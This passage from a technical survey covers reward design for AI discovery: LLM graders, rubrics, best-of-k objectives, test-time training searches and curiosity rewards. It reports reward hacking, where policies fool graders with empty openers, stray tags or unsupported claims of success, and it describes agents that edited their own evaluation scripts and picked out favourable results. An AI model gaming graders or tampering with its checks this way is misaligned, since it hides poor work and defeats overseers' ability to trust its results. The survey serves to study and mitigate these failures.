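|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 11.3% |
| math-verify | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| general-verifier, a small specialised model | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 29.7% |

The small specialised grader was right about most of the disputed answers, but training with it made the model worse. A likely reason is that a policy can earn reward by fooling the grader instead of learning mathematics. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same grader on a standard set of school competition problems and found that it accepted a single blank space as the correct answer 66.8% of the time.

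In their other design, the grader reads the whole solution and has no reference answer. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the grader was the much larger Qwen3-32B. To train the grader, Aggarwal and colleagues collected the policy's solutions, used GPT-OSS-120B to label them right or wrong, and rewarded the grader for matching the labels on 18,774 examples. They then trained the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers a program could not reliably check, using the grader's scores as the reward.

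The policy's average on five sets of competition problems rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. With the best conventional reward model, which outputs a number without reasoning first, it rose only to 36.1%. It reached 41.9% when Qwen3-32B did the grading without the extra training, and 38.8% when the small model graded itself. Graders trained on other models' solutions did worse (41.1% and 40.4%) than the untrained Qwen3-32B, which suggests that a grader needs training on the kinds of mistakes it will grade. These tests check only final answers, so although the policy solved more problems, its arguments may not have become more rigorous.

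### Rubrics

A grader that gives one overall score has to decide for itself what matters. A rubric tells it, by listing specific criteria and the points for each. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the marks into a reward:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the solution meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that criterion. Criteria with negative points penalise errors, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

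Mang and colleagues illustrate their rubrics with the simple task of proving that the points (0,0), (4,0), (4,4) and (0,4) form a square. The version below divides the rubric's ten points among separate criteria and applies them to a proof that calculates that each side is 4, then asserts that the shape has equal sides and a right angle and is therefore a square.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
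|---|---|---|
| States which properties would make the shape a square | 1 | 1 |
| Shows that all four sides are equal | 3 | 3 |
| Shows that one angle is a right angle | 3 | 0 |
| Names the definition that links these properties to the conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| States the conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves no logical gap | 1 | 0 |

The reward is 0.6, although the argument does not rule out a tilted rhombus. Points from easy criteria have made up for a missing essential one, and a policy can learn to collect them. The designer can cut this reward to 0.3 by awarding six points only when both geometric criteria are met, and none otherwise. The rubric should also allow for other methods, such as a proof that uses the diagonals.

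Mang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, and trained a small grader to apply the rubrics. The new reward raised the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the longer, more detailed solutions. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, but a comparison with human marks showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

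In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to grade full olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B applied it during training with GRPO. Their 4-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. Reinforcement learning also trained it to continue from another model's summaries of its progress. This training raised its score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on another only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

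### How policies exploit graders

A grader can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still be a poor reward. Suppose a policy's honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, and that in 1% of its attempts it writes only the word "Solution", which the grader accepts 70% of the time. If the grader makes no other mistakes, it is wrong about only 0.7% of the attempts. But the average reward is about 0.11, so the empty answer has an advantage of about +0.59 on average, while an honest attempt has one slightly below zero. Training will make the empty answer more common until it replaces the honest attempts.

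Zhao and colleagues saw this happen in one training run, when their policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had the reference answer to compare them with. In further tests, this grader and Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" alone between about 60% and 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a single colon up to 35% of the time. On a set of general questions, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted each of these empty answers no more than about 4% of the time. Even a small error rate matters in training, though, if the policy can find the cases the grader gets wrong.

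In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on school arithmetic learned to add extra brackets and HTML tags that fooled the small model grading it. The scores it received rose sharply, but its real accuracy peaked early.

Confident language can also earn marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric when the requested derivation was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of the prompts. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, even if the answers were poor.

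Rubrics often reward length because most criteria give points for including something in a solution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues with largely medical criteria, in which 90.2% of the points were for including something. Training made the answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The rubric grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. A long proof could similarly get an undeserved high score on a mathematical rubric by mentioning every expected lemma.

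Models trained this way do not always exploit the grader. In Qu and colleagues' study, a team member read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, though the automatic grader was sometimes slightly generous. However, that grader was Gemini 3 Pro, not the weaker model that had supplied the training rewards.

### Remedies

One remedy is to retrain the grader on examples of the bad answers it accepts. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The two retrained graders almost never accepted an empty opener, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human markers. However, on one set of general reasoning questions, the larger one still accepted a lone comma as a correct answer about 5% of the time. Asking an ordinary grader to reason first,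 or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help.

A grader fixed in this way can still fall behind as the policy changes. Mang and colleagues warn that a fixed grader may also undervalue new but valid reasoning, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to discover mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore alternates between training the prover and training the verifier on the prover's latest proofs. To label those proofs, the verifier reads each one many times, and the meta-verifier checks every fault it reports. If enough readings confirm the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reading finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

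Repeated reading helps most with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of finding an error, at least one of ten readings will find it 89% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of error, ten readings are no better than one, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

Other remedies change the rubric or the training. *OPD Before RL* requires the grader to quote the lines that support each mark, so an unsupported claim of success earns no marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the policy cannot tune itself to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training starts. In the arithmetic experiment, a penalty on steep gradients prevented the worst exploitation and let a weaker grader match the results of a stronger one.

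Designers can also have a program do part of the grading. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses mechanical checks wherever a criterion allows them and shows the grader only the material it needs for the rest. The Principia experiments suggest why this should help. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained with three different checkers, the overall averages ranged from 28.7% to 30.5% on problems with mostly numerical answers, but from 9.5% to 31.8% on problems with complex answers. In the square proof, a program could confirm the lengths and the right angle, but a grader would still have to judge whether the written argument connects them to the conclusion.

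## Rewarding the best result instead of the average

A search for a new theorem or material needs one excellent result, and the quality of the failed attempts hardly matters. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of a single attempt, which favours a policy that is reliably adequate over one that is usually poor and occasionally brilliant. If $R(a)$ is the reward for attempt $a$, the standard objective is

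$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\big]$$

and the alternative is the expected maximum of $k$ attempts:

$$J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_k\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\max(R(a_1),\dots,R(a_k))\big]$$

Researchers call this max@k. When every reward is 0 or 1, it is the same as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Suppose policy A scores 0.6 on every attempt, while policy B scores 1.0 on 2% of attempts and 0.2 on the rest. B averages only about 0.22, but its best score in $k$ attempts is 1.0 unless all $k$ score 0.2, so its expected maximum is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.98^k$.

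| Attempts | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 35 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

B overtakes A at 35 attempts, so the better policy depends on how many attempts the laboratory can afford.

### The best step within one attempt

In some tasks a single attempt passes through many candidate results. An agent that designs drugs by chaining chemical reactions produces a new molecule at every step, and the best one may come in the middle. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows. They replaced the usual sum of rewards with a maximum:

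$$Q_{\max}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r_t,\ \gamma\, Q_{\max}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\big]$$

The first test was a small grid of gold mines. The standard agent took the route with the largest total, 27.5, on which the richest mine was worth 6. The agent rewarded for its best result took a route with a total of 26.8 that included a mine worth 9. In simulated drug design, with the same 400,000 training steps, the best molecules' predicted activity rose from 7.89 to 7.97 against one HIV target, from 7.55 to 7.67 against a second and from 9.05 to 9.20 against a third. These gains are small, and the scores came from predictive models instead of experiments.

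The equation is correct only if nothing is random. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) give a counterexample in *To the Max*. An agent has already earned 6 and can choose between a gamble that gives a reward of 12 or 0 and a safer action that gives 9 or 7, with equal chances in each case. Including the 6, the expected best reward is 9 for the gamble and 8 for the safer action. But the 2020 equation averages the later rewards before comparing them with the 6. This gives $\max(6,6)=6$ for the gamble and $\max(6,8)=8$ for the safer action, so an agent using the equation chooses the safer action even though the gamble has the higher expected best reward.

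Veviurko and colleagues tell the agent the best reward it has earned so far, $y$, and define the value of a state as the expected maximum of $y$ and all future rewards. An agent that already has a good result can then take a risky next step, because a failure won't erase that result. Their method learned faster than standard ones in simulated mazes.

### The best of many attempts

More often, the designer wants the best of many separate attempts. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a network to write formulas that fit a set of data, where only the best formula matters. Their risk-seeking policy gradient ignores all but the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts:

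$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta;\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\ \big|\ R(a)\ge R_\varepsilon(\theta)\big]$$

Here $R_\varepsilon$ is the score that separates the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of results from the rest. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, policy A has a value of 0.6 and policy B has a value of 1.0. On standard test problems, the method recovered the exact formula more often than several other methods, including Eureqa, the leading program at the time.

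Training on max@k directly is harder, because the reward belongs to a group of attempts. If every attempt in the group receives the group's best score, training also reinforces the poor attempts that happened to be in the same group as a good one, which *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, describe a way to give each attempt its own credit, the expected improvement:

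$$s(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ R(a)-W_{k-1}\big)\big]$$

where $W_{k-1}$ is the best score among $k-1$ other attempts. Suppose a policy uses A's method half the time and B's method half the time, with $k=100$. Standard training gives A's method an advantage of +0.19 and B's an advantage of −0.19. Under max@k, A's method earns almost no credit, since some other attempt has nearly always scored 0.6 already. B's method earns about 0.003, which is its 2% chance of a perfect score, times the 37% chance that nobody else got one, times the gain of 0.4. Training therefore shifts towards B.

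The credit is never negative, which makes the updates noisy. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline so that the credits in every batch average zero. With a small Llama model, this cut the variance of the updates by 77.4% compared with an earlier method from Google DeepMind.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) introduced that earlier method in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* and trained models with different values of $k$. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics and on the easier part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles.

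| Problems | $k$ in training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Puzzles | 1 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Puzzles | 8 | 29.7% | 43.1% |

On mathematics, the model solved more problems within 16 attempts but became somewhat less reliable. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it improved on both measures. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis used $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then $k=1$, and got the gains at larger $k$ without losing accuracy on single attempts. Even for a model with 2 billion parameters, 1,000 training steps took about four hours on 128 TPU chips.

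*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training on pass@k can lower single-attempt accuracy. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, pass@k multiplies that problem's usual update by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=10$, the factor is about 9.1 for a problem solved 1% of the time and 0.02 for one solved half the time. Training therefore concentrates on the hard problems, and the changes that help with them can make the model worse at the easy ones. However, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found no loss in single-attempt accuracy in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, and their models kept producing varied answers.

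### TTT-Discover and AlphaEvolve

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a single open problem and discards the trained model once it has produced one great solution, whereas all the methods above train a policy for later use. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps. In each step, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and the method updates the model's weights. A run costs about $500.

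The objective has a dial, $\beta$, that sets how much the best attempts count. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), a follow-up, writes it for a given starting solution as

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{\beta R(a)}\big]$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the maximum. Policy A is worth 0.6 for every $\beta$. Policy B is worth 0.22 near $\beta=0$, 0.61 at $\beta=10$ and 0.80 at $\beta=20$. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ during training.

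Most attempts begin from an earlier solution. The program chooses that solution by the best result any attempt has reached from it, with a bonus for solutions it has rarely used as starting points.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, also builds on earlier solutions, but its language models never change. It stores past attempts, selects promising ones by rules modelled on evolution, and puts them in the next prompt, so the prompts contain better examples as the search goes on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two on problems where a step function proves a bound and a program can calculate exactly how good the bound is. One is Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955, about splitting the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. The others are two inequalities from analysis.

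| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 separate attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

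TTT-Discover set records on two of the three problems. OpenEvolve, an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, did worse with the same model and number of attempts, but a limit on text length cut off many of its answers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. On minimum overlap, 25,600 independent attempts also beat AlphaEvolve, so some of the progress there came from a newer model or more sampling.

A separate experiment tested the parts of the method individually on one task. The task was to write a fast program for an Nvidia H100 chip, and the best human entry in a competition ran in 1,371 microseconds.

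| Version | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Fixed $\beta$ | 1,484 |
| Average reward as the objective | 1,986 |
| No training, but reuse of earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full objective, but no reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither training nor reuse | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the biggest difference. With reuse, training for the average result barely helped, while the objective that favours the best attempts nearly halved the time. Each figure comes from the best program in a single run, so only the large gaps are informative.

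TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually, because a pass-or-fail reward such as Lean's proof check gives the model nothing to learn from until an attempt succeeds. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to this kind of training, but it too works on problems with a numerical score.

### Rewriting the objective during the search

Sometimes the right score is too expensive to compute for every candidate. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, wanted a faster solver for large cases of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be hopeless with 1,000, and testing every design at full size would take too long. Their system, built on GPT-5.2, therefore writes new proxy objectives as well as new solvers. It ranks the solvers by a vote in which objective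 $i$ has the weight

$$w_i \propto \max(\tilde\tau_i, 0)\cdot 0.9^{\,\text{age}_i}$$

where $\tilde\tau_i$ measures how well its ranking agrees with those of the other objectives. An objective that disagrees with most of the others gets no vote, and older objectives gradually lose influence.

The search produced 414 solvers and 42 objectives. On problems with 2,560 variables, the top-ranked solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the median for a tuned version of the original solver was above 25 million. The vote also moved a misleading candidate down to 172nd place. An objective written by an expert had ranked this solver second because its results on small problems fitted a smooth curve, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables.

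But the expert's objective, used alone throughout, produced the fastest solver, at about 497,000 steps. A repeat of that run did badly, getting no further than 640 variables. One or two runs of each kind are too few to establish that changing the objective gives better results on average.

The vote could also entrench a mistake. Agreement among the objectives is good evidence only if they have different faults, and a single language model wrote nearly all of them. A second agent reviews the weights, but it runs on the same model. In early trials with fewer restrictions, the agents drifted from the goal, edited the scripts that evaluated them and picked out favourable results. Zhang and colleagues then limited what each agent could change.

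### Lucky scores and faulty scorers

A maximum is far more sensitive than an average to rare errors in the score. Suppose 1,000 solutions are all truly worth 0.6, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their average will be very close to 0.6, but the best will score about 0.76 by luck. A bug that gives a perfect score to one attempt in 1,000 barely changes the average, but it has a 63% chance of affecting at least one attempt in a batch of 1,000. In the 25,600 attempts of a TTT-Discover run, it would affect about 26, and the objective would reinforce those more strongly than any legitimate solution.

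Yuksekgonul and colleagues got noisy results in a second programming competition, which used AMD chips whose speed varied from machine to machine. They tested their programs on three machines and found a different winner on each. None of their programs beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin.

Even a precise score can stop reflecting progress toward the real goal when it is near the top of its range. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on one held-out data set. Some of the new steps directly optimised the benchmark's formula. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, cautioned that such gains may not lead to new biological insights. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for better ways to train a language model. The search's internal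 score reached record highs while performance on the external target did not change.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports the same problem in an evolutionary search and adds a second stage that retests the best programs on larger tasks. This works as long as the search doesn't also train on the second test.

Searches can also lose variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that most updates in ordinary training on verifiable rewards are overtraining when the aim is to solve a problem in at least one of many attempts. Max@k slows the loss of variety by giving little credit to a method that other attempts already use. A search that keeps building on its current best solution can still miss a better approach that scores poorly at first, so TTT-Discover gives a bonus to less-explored starting points.

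### The elliptic-curve records

The 2026 race to find elliptic curves of high rank used a score with no noise. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, so a search is judged by the highest rank it finds, not the average.

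The record rank was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when it rose to 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 within a few days. They used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Others have since found three curves of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist and one of the searchers, estimates that they examined about $10^{19}$ curves, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

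With so many candidates, even a tiny error rate in the score would have produced many false records if the score were the only evidence. But independent points on a curve prove a lower bound on its rank. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, gives the equation of one of the three curves and 32 points on it. Anyone can substitute the points into the equation and run a standard calculation to confirm that they are independent. Missing a point can only make a searcher underestimate the rank.

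All the new curves rely on a technique that Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which slices a particular surface to find promising curves, though Li has since found other surfaces that work. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta that settling this would seem to need a new idea. A system rewarded for rank would get nothing for such an idea until it led to a curve of higher rank, and would never get anything for a proof that no higher rank exists.

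## Rewarding surprise, information gain and compression

Searching for a record requires somebody to choose a score, whereas curiosity rewards depend only on what the agent has seen, expected or learned. They appeal to people building an AI scientist because the agent would choose its own experiments.

### Visit counts and prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward, the bonus for new states, can shrink with each visit. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, a common form is

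$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent keeps moving on. But no two pictures from a moving camera match exactly, so every picture counts as new unless the designer adds a model that decides which pictures are alike. Even where counting works, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that the agent ends up visiting every reachable state equally often, and then its learning stagnates.

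Prediction error avoids counting. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation $x_{t+1}$, and it earns more when the prediction is worse:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$$

This quantity is the surprisal. An observation with a predicted probability of one half gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. Many systems use the distance between the predicted and actual observations instead.

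In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents never saw the game score, but the better version still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play. Agents learned to avoid dying because death returned them to the start, which they could already predict. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other sustained such long rallies that the game's emulator broke. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matched the score because game designers arrange levels to keep showing players something new. Nature isn't designed this way, so the result may not carry over to scientific research.

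Their last experiment put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. With 1,024 equally likely channels, even a perfect model's surprise would be 10 bits at every channel change, while the rest of the maze would become predictable and stop producing reward. This is called the "noisy TV" problem. The television drastically slowed the agents' search for the goal, although some reached it consistently after much longer training.

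Several fixes for the noisy-TV problem work only in some cases. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one method that ignored whatever the agent could not affect, which failed once the agent had a remote control and could affect the television. Its successor, random network distillation, has the agent predict the output of an unchanging random network at each state, so the correct answer for a given state is fixed. But the agent can still get stuck if that network's input is the noisy picture.

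*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the television as reward hacking, and proposes rewarding the agent for increases in prediction error and penalizing it for decreases. The agent gets a bonus when it turns to the television and loses it when it looks away, so it gains nothing more by continuing to watch. Bonuses and penalties cancel in the same way everywhere else, so they can guide an agent towards some other goal but can't serve as the goal themselves.

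### Information gain

An observation can be surprising without being informative. Information gain measures how far it changes the agent's beliefs about a set of hypotheses $h$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. After a positive result, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, so the information gain is $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits. A negative result gives the same gain in favour of the other hypothesis. The two results are equally likely, so each has a surprisal of 1 bit. An unrelated toss of a fair coin also has a surprisal of 1 bit, but it leaves both hypotheses at 0.5, so the information gain is zero. Repeating the test adds only about 0.21 bits on average, and the expected total can't exceed 1 bit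 however many times the test is repeated, because the initial uncertainty was 1 bit.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used this measure, called Bayesian surprise in the paper, to steer a language model's search for findings in 21 real data sets. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, tests the hypothesis by writing and running code, shows the model the results and asks again. The share of "true" answers in each round gives the model's belief before and after the test. A hypothesis counts as a discovery only if the average belief crosses 50%. With 500 hypotheses per data set, the search found 5% to 29% more discoveries than other search methods. Experts also found 67% of the discoveries they reviewed surprising.

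The remaining third shows a limitation of the reward, which uses what the model doesn't know as a proxy for what science doesn't know. If designers also trained the model on this reward, the model could earn more by reporting a confident wrong belief before the test and correcting it afterward.

AutoDiscovery also judged each hypothesis against the model's original beliefs, ignoring what the search had already found, so it could repeatedly count variations on one result as surprises. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Correcting the reward did not help the search find more genuine surprises. The reward influenced which branch of the search to extend, but the system still picked the next hypothesis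 on that branch at random. Filtering out hypotheses that earlier results had settled, and favouring ones unlike those already tested, raised the yield of genuine surprises by about 31%.

Information gain also depends on which hypotheses the agent can consider. A short program can generate the digits of π, but Schmidhuber notes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) that a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited run of recent digits can do no better than guess the next one. It would gain no information from them, just as it gains none from noise. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this limit by having a language model propose new families of models, while a numerical program fits them, weighs them against the evidence and helps choose experiments to distinguish them. On four benchmarks,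 this gave more accurate final predictions than agents relying on a language model's own judgement.

### Learning progress

Exact information gain requires a probability for every hypothesis, which an ordinary neural network does not supply. Learning progress measures the improvement in the network's predictions directly:

$$r_t = e(x_t\mid\theta_t)-e(x_t\mid\theta_{t+1})$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the network's weights before and after it trains on the observation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1990 and switched to rewarding improvement in prediction in 1991. With this change, white noise should stop earning reward on average, because the network can't get better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops the same idea for complex environments but still describes robust exploration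 around noisy televisions as an open problem.

The improvement from a single training step is a very noisy measurement. The formula also ignores forgetting. If the error on some observation falls from 10 to 2, the agent earns a reward of 8. If later training pushes the error back to 10, the agent loses no reward and can earn the 8 again.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead add up the change in error over everything the agent has seen, so that forgetting costs as much as learning earned. Without discounting, most terms cancel and the total reward for a run is

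$$\sum_t \big[e(x_t\mid\theta_t)-e(x_t\mid\theta_{\mathrm{end}})\big]$$

The reward for each observation is the error on it at the time of the visit minus the error on it at the end of training. The final error is unknown in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it.

The test used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the learnable half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives the average prediction error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

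| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agents rewarded using visit counts or one-step progress also did worse than one moving at random. The critic worked well, but only in this small artificial world, where a random walk easily reaches the learnable cells.

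Rewarding learning progress has another fault that the grid does not show. An agent that memorises a page of random digits earns a large reward because its predictions for that page improve from chance to perfect, even though it has found no pattern.

### Compression progress

Compression progress removes the reward for memorising by counting the size of the model. The total description length is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the bits needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help:

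$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data}\mid\text{model})$$

The reward is the number of bits saved, $L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}}$, with the old and new models tested on the same data. Memorising random digits adds as many bits to the model as it removes from the data, so it earns no reward.

A real law saves bits if there is enough data. Storing 1,000 measurements at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits. A law that takes 200 bits to write and leaves 3 bits of unexplained detail per measurement reduces the total to 3,200, so the agent's reward for finding it is 4,800. With only ten measurements, the law would raise the total from 80 bits to 230, and the agent would do better to keep the raw numbers.

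Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, made this the basis of a general theory of curiosity that he had been developing since 1990. He calls data $D$ beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it in few bits. If $B(D,t)$ is this beauty at time $t$, the data's interestingness is the rate at which it increases:

$$I(D,t)\propto\frac{\partial B(D,t)}{\partial t}$$

A dark room is perfectly compressible and a screen of white noise is incompressible. Both are boring because an observer cannot learn to compress either one any further. A song becomes dull after ten plays, but one with completely unfamiliar rhythms and harmonies may also seem dull because the listener cannot yet find its patterns. The most interesting song has patterns that the listener doesn't know but can learn quickly.

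On this theory, scientists look for experiments whose results they can compress in new ways. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that compresses countless observations of falling apples and other objects, and Einstein's theory compressed them further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Artists combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts. Schmidhuber explains jokes in the same way. The main difference between science and art is that scientists state the new regularity formally, whereas someone enjoying a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

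The physics examples fit the theory well, but the evidence on art and humour was largely anecdotal. Schmidhuber proposed experiments to check whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. A more practical weakness of the theory as an objective for an AI scientist is that every bit saved counts equally. An agent with a camera in a garden might save more bits by modelling how leaves flicker than by discovering the cause of a disease, because video takes up so much space.

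Computing the reward exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the agent would have to retest its model on its entire history after every improvement. The systems that Schmidhuber and colleagues built between 1990 and 2002 therefore used approximations. In the last of them, two programs proposed experiments and bet on the results, and the loser transferred intrinsic reward to the winner. Each program was therefore rewarded for finding regularities that the other had not yet learned. Some of these systems collected external rewards faster than agents without curiosity.

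### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent can measure compression progress only after doing the work, but it has to decide beforehand what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it continues. They ask whether past progress helps predict future progress.

They treat the agent's compressed experience and a new object as one string of bits, $x$. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, $K^r(x)$ falls in sudden drops, each a breakthrough, until it reaches the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ with no time limit. The agent has seen this curve up to some $r$ and has to judge whether it will drop again.

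For the proofs, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure effort by the complexity of the models considered so far, in bits. If the last drop came at complexity $m$ and the agent has now reached complexity $t$, the stagnation length is $t-m$. The chance of any further drop is then about

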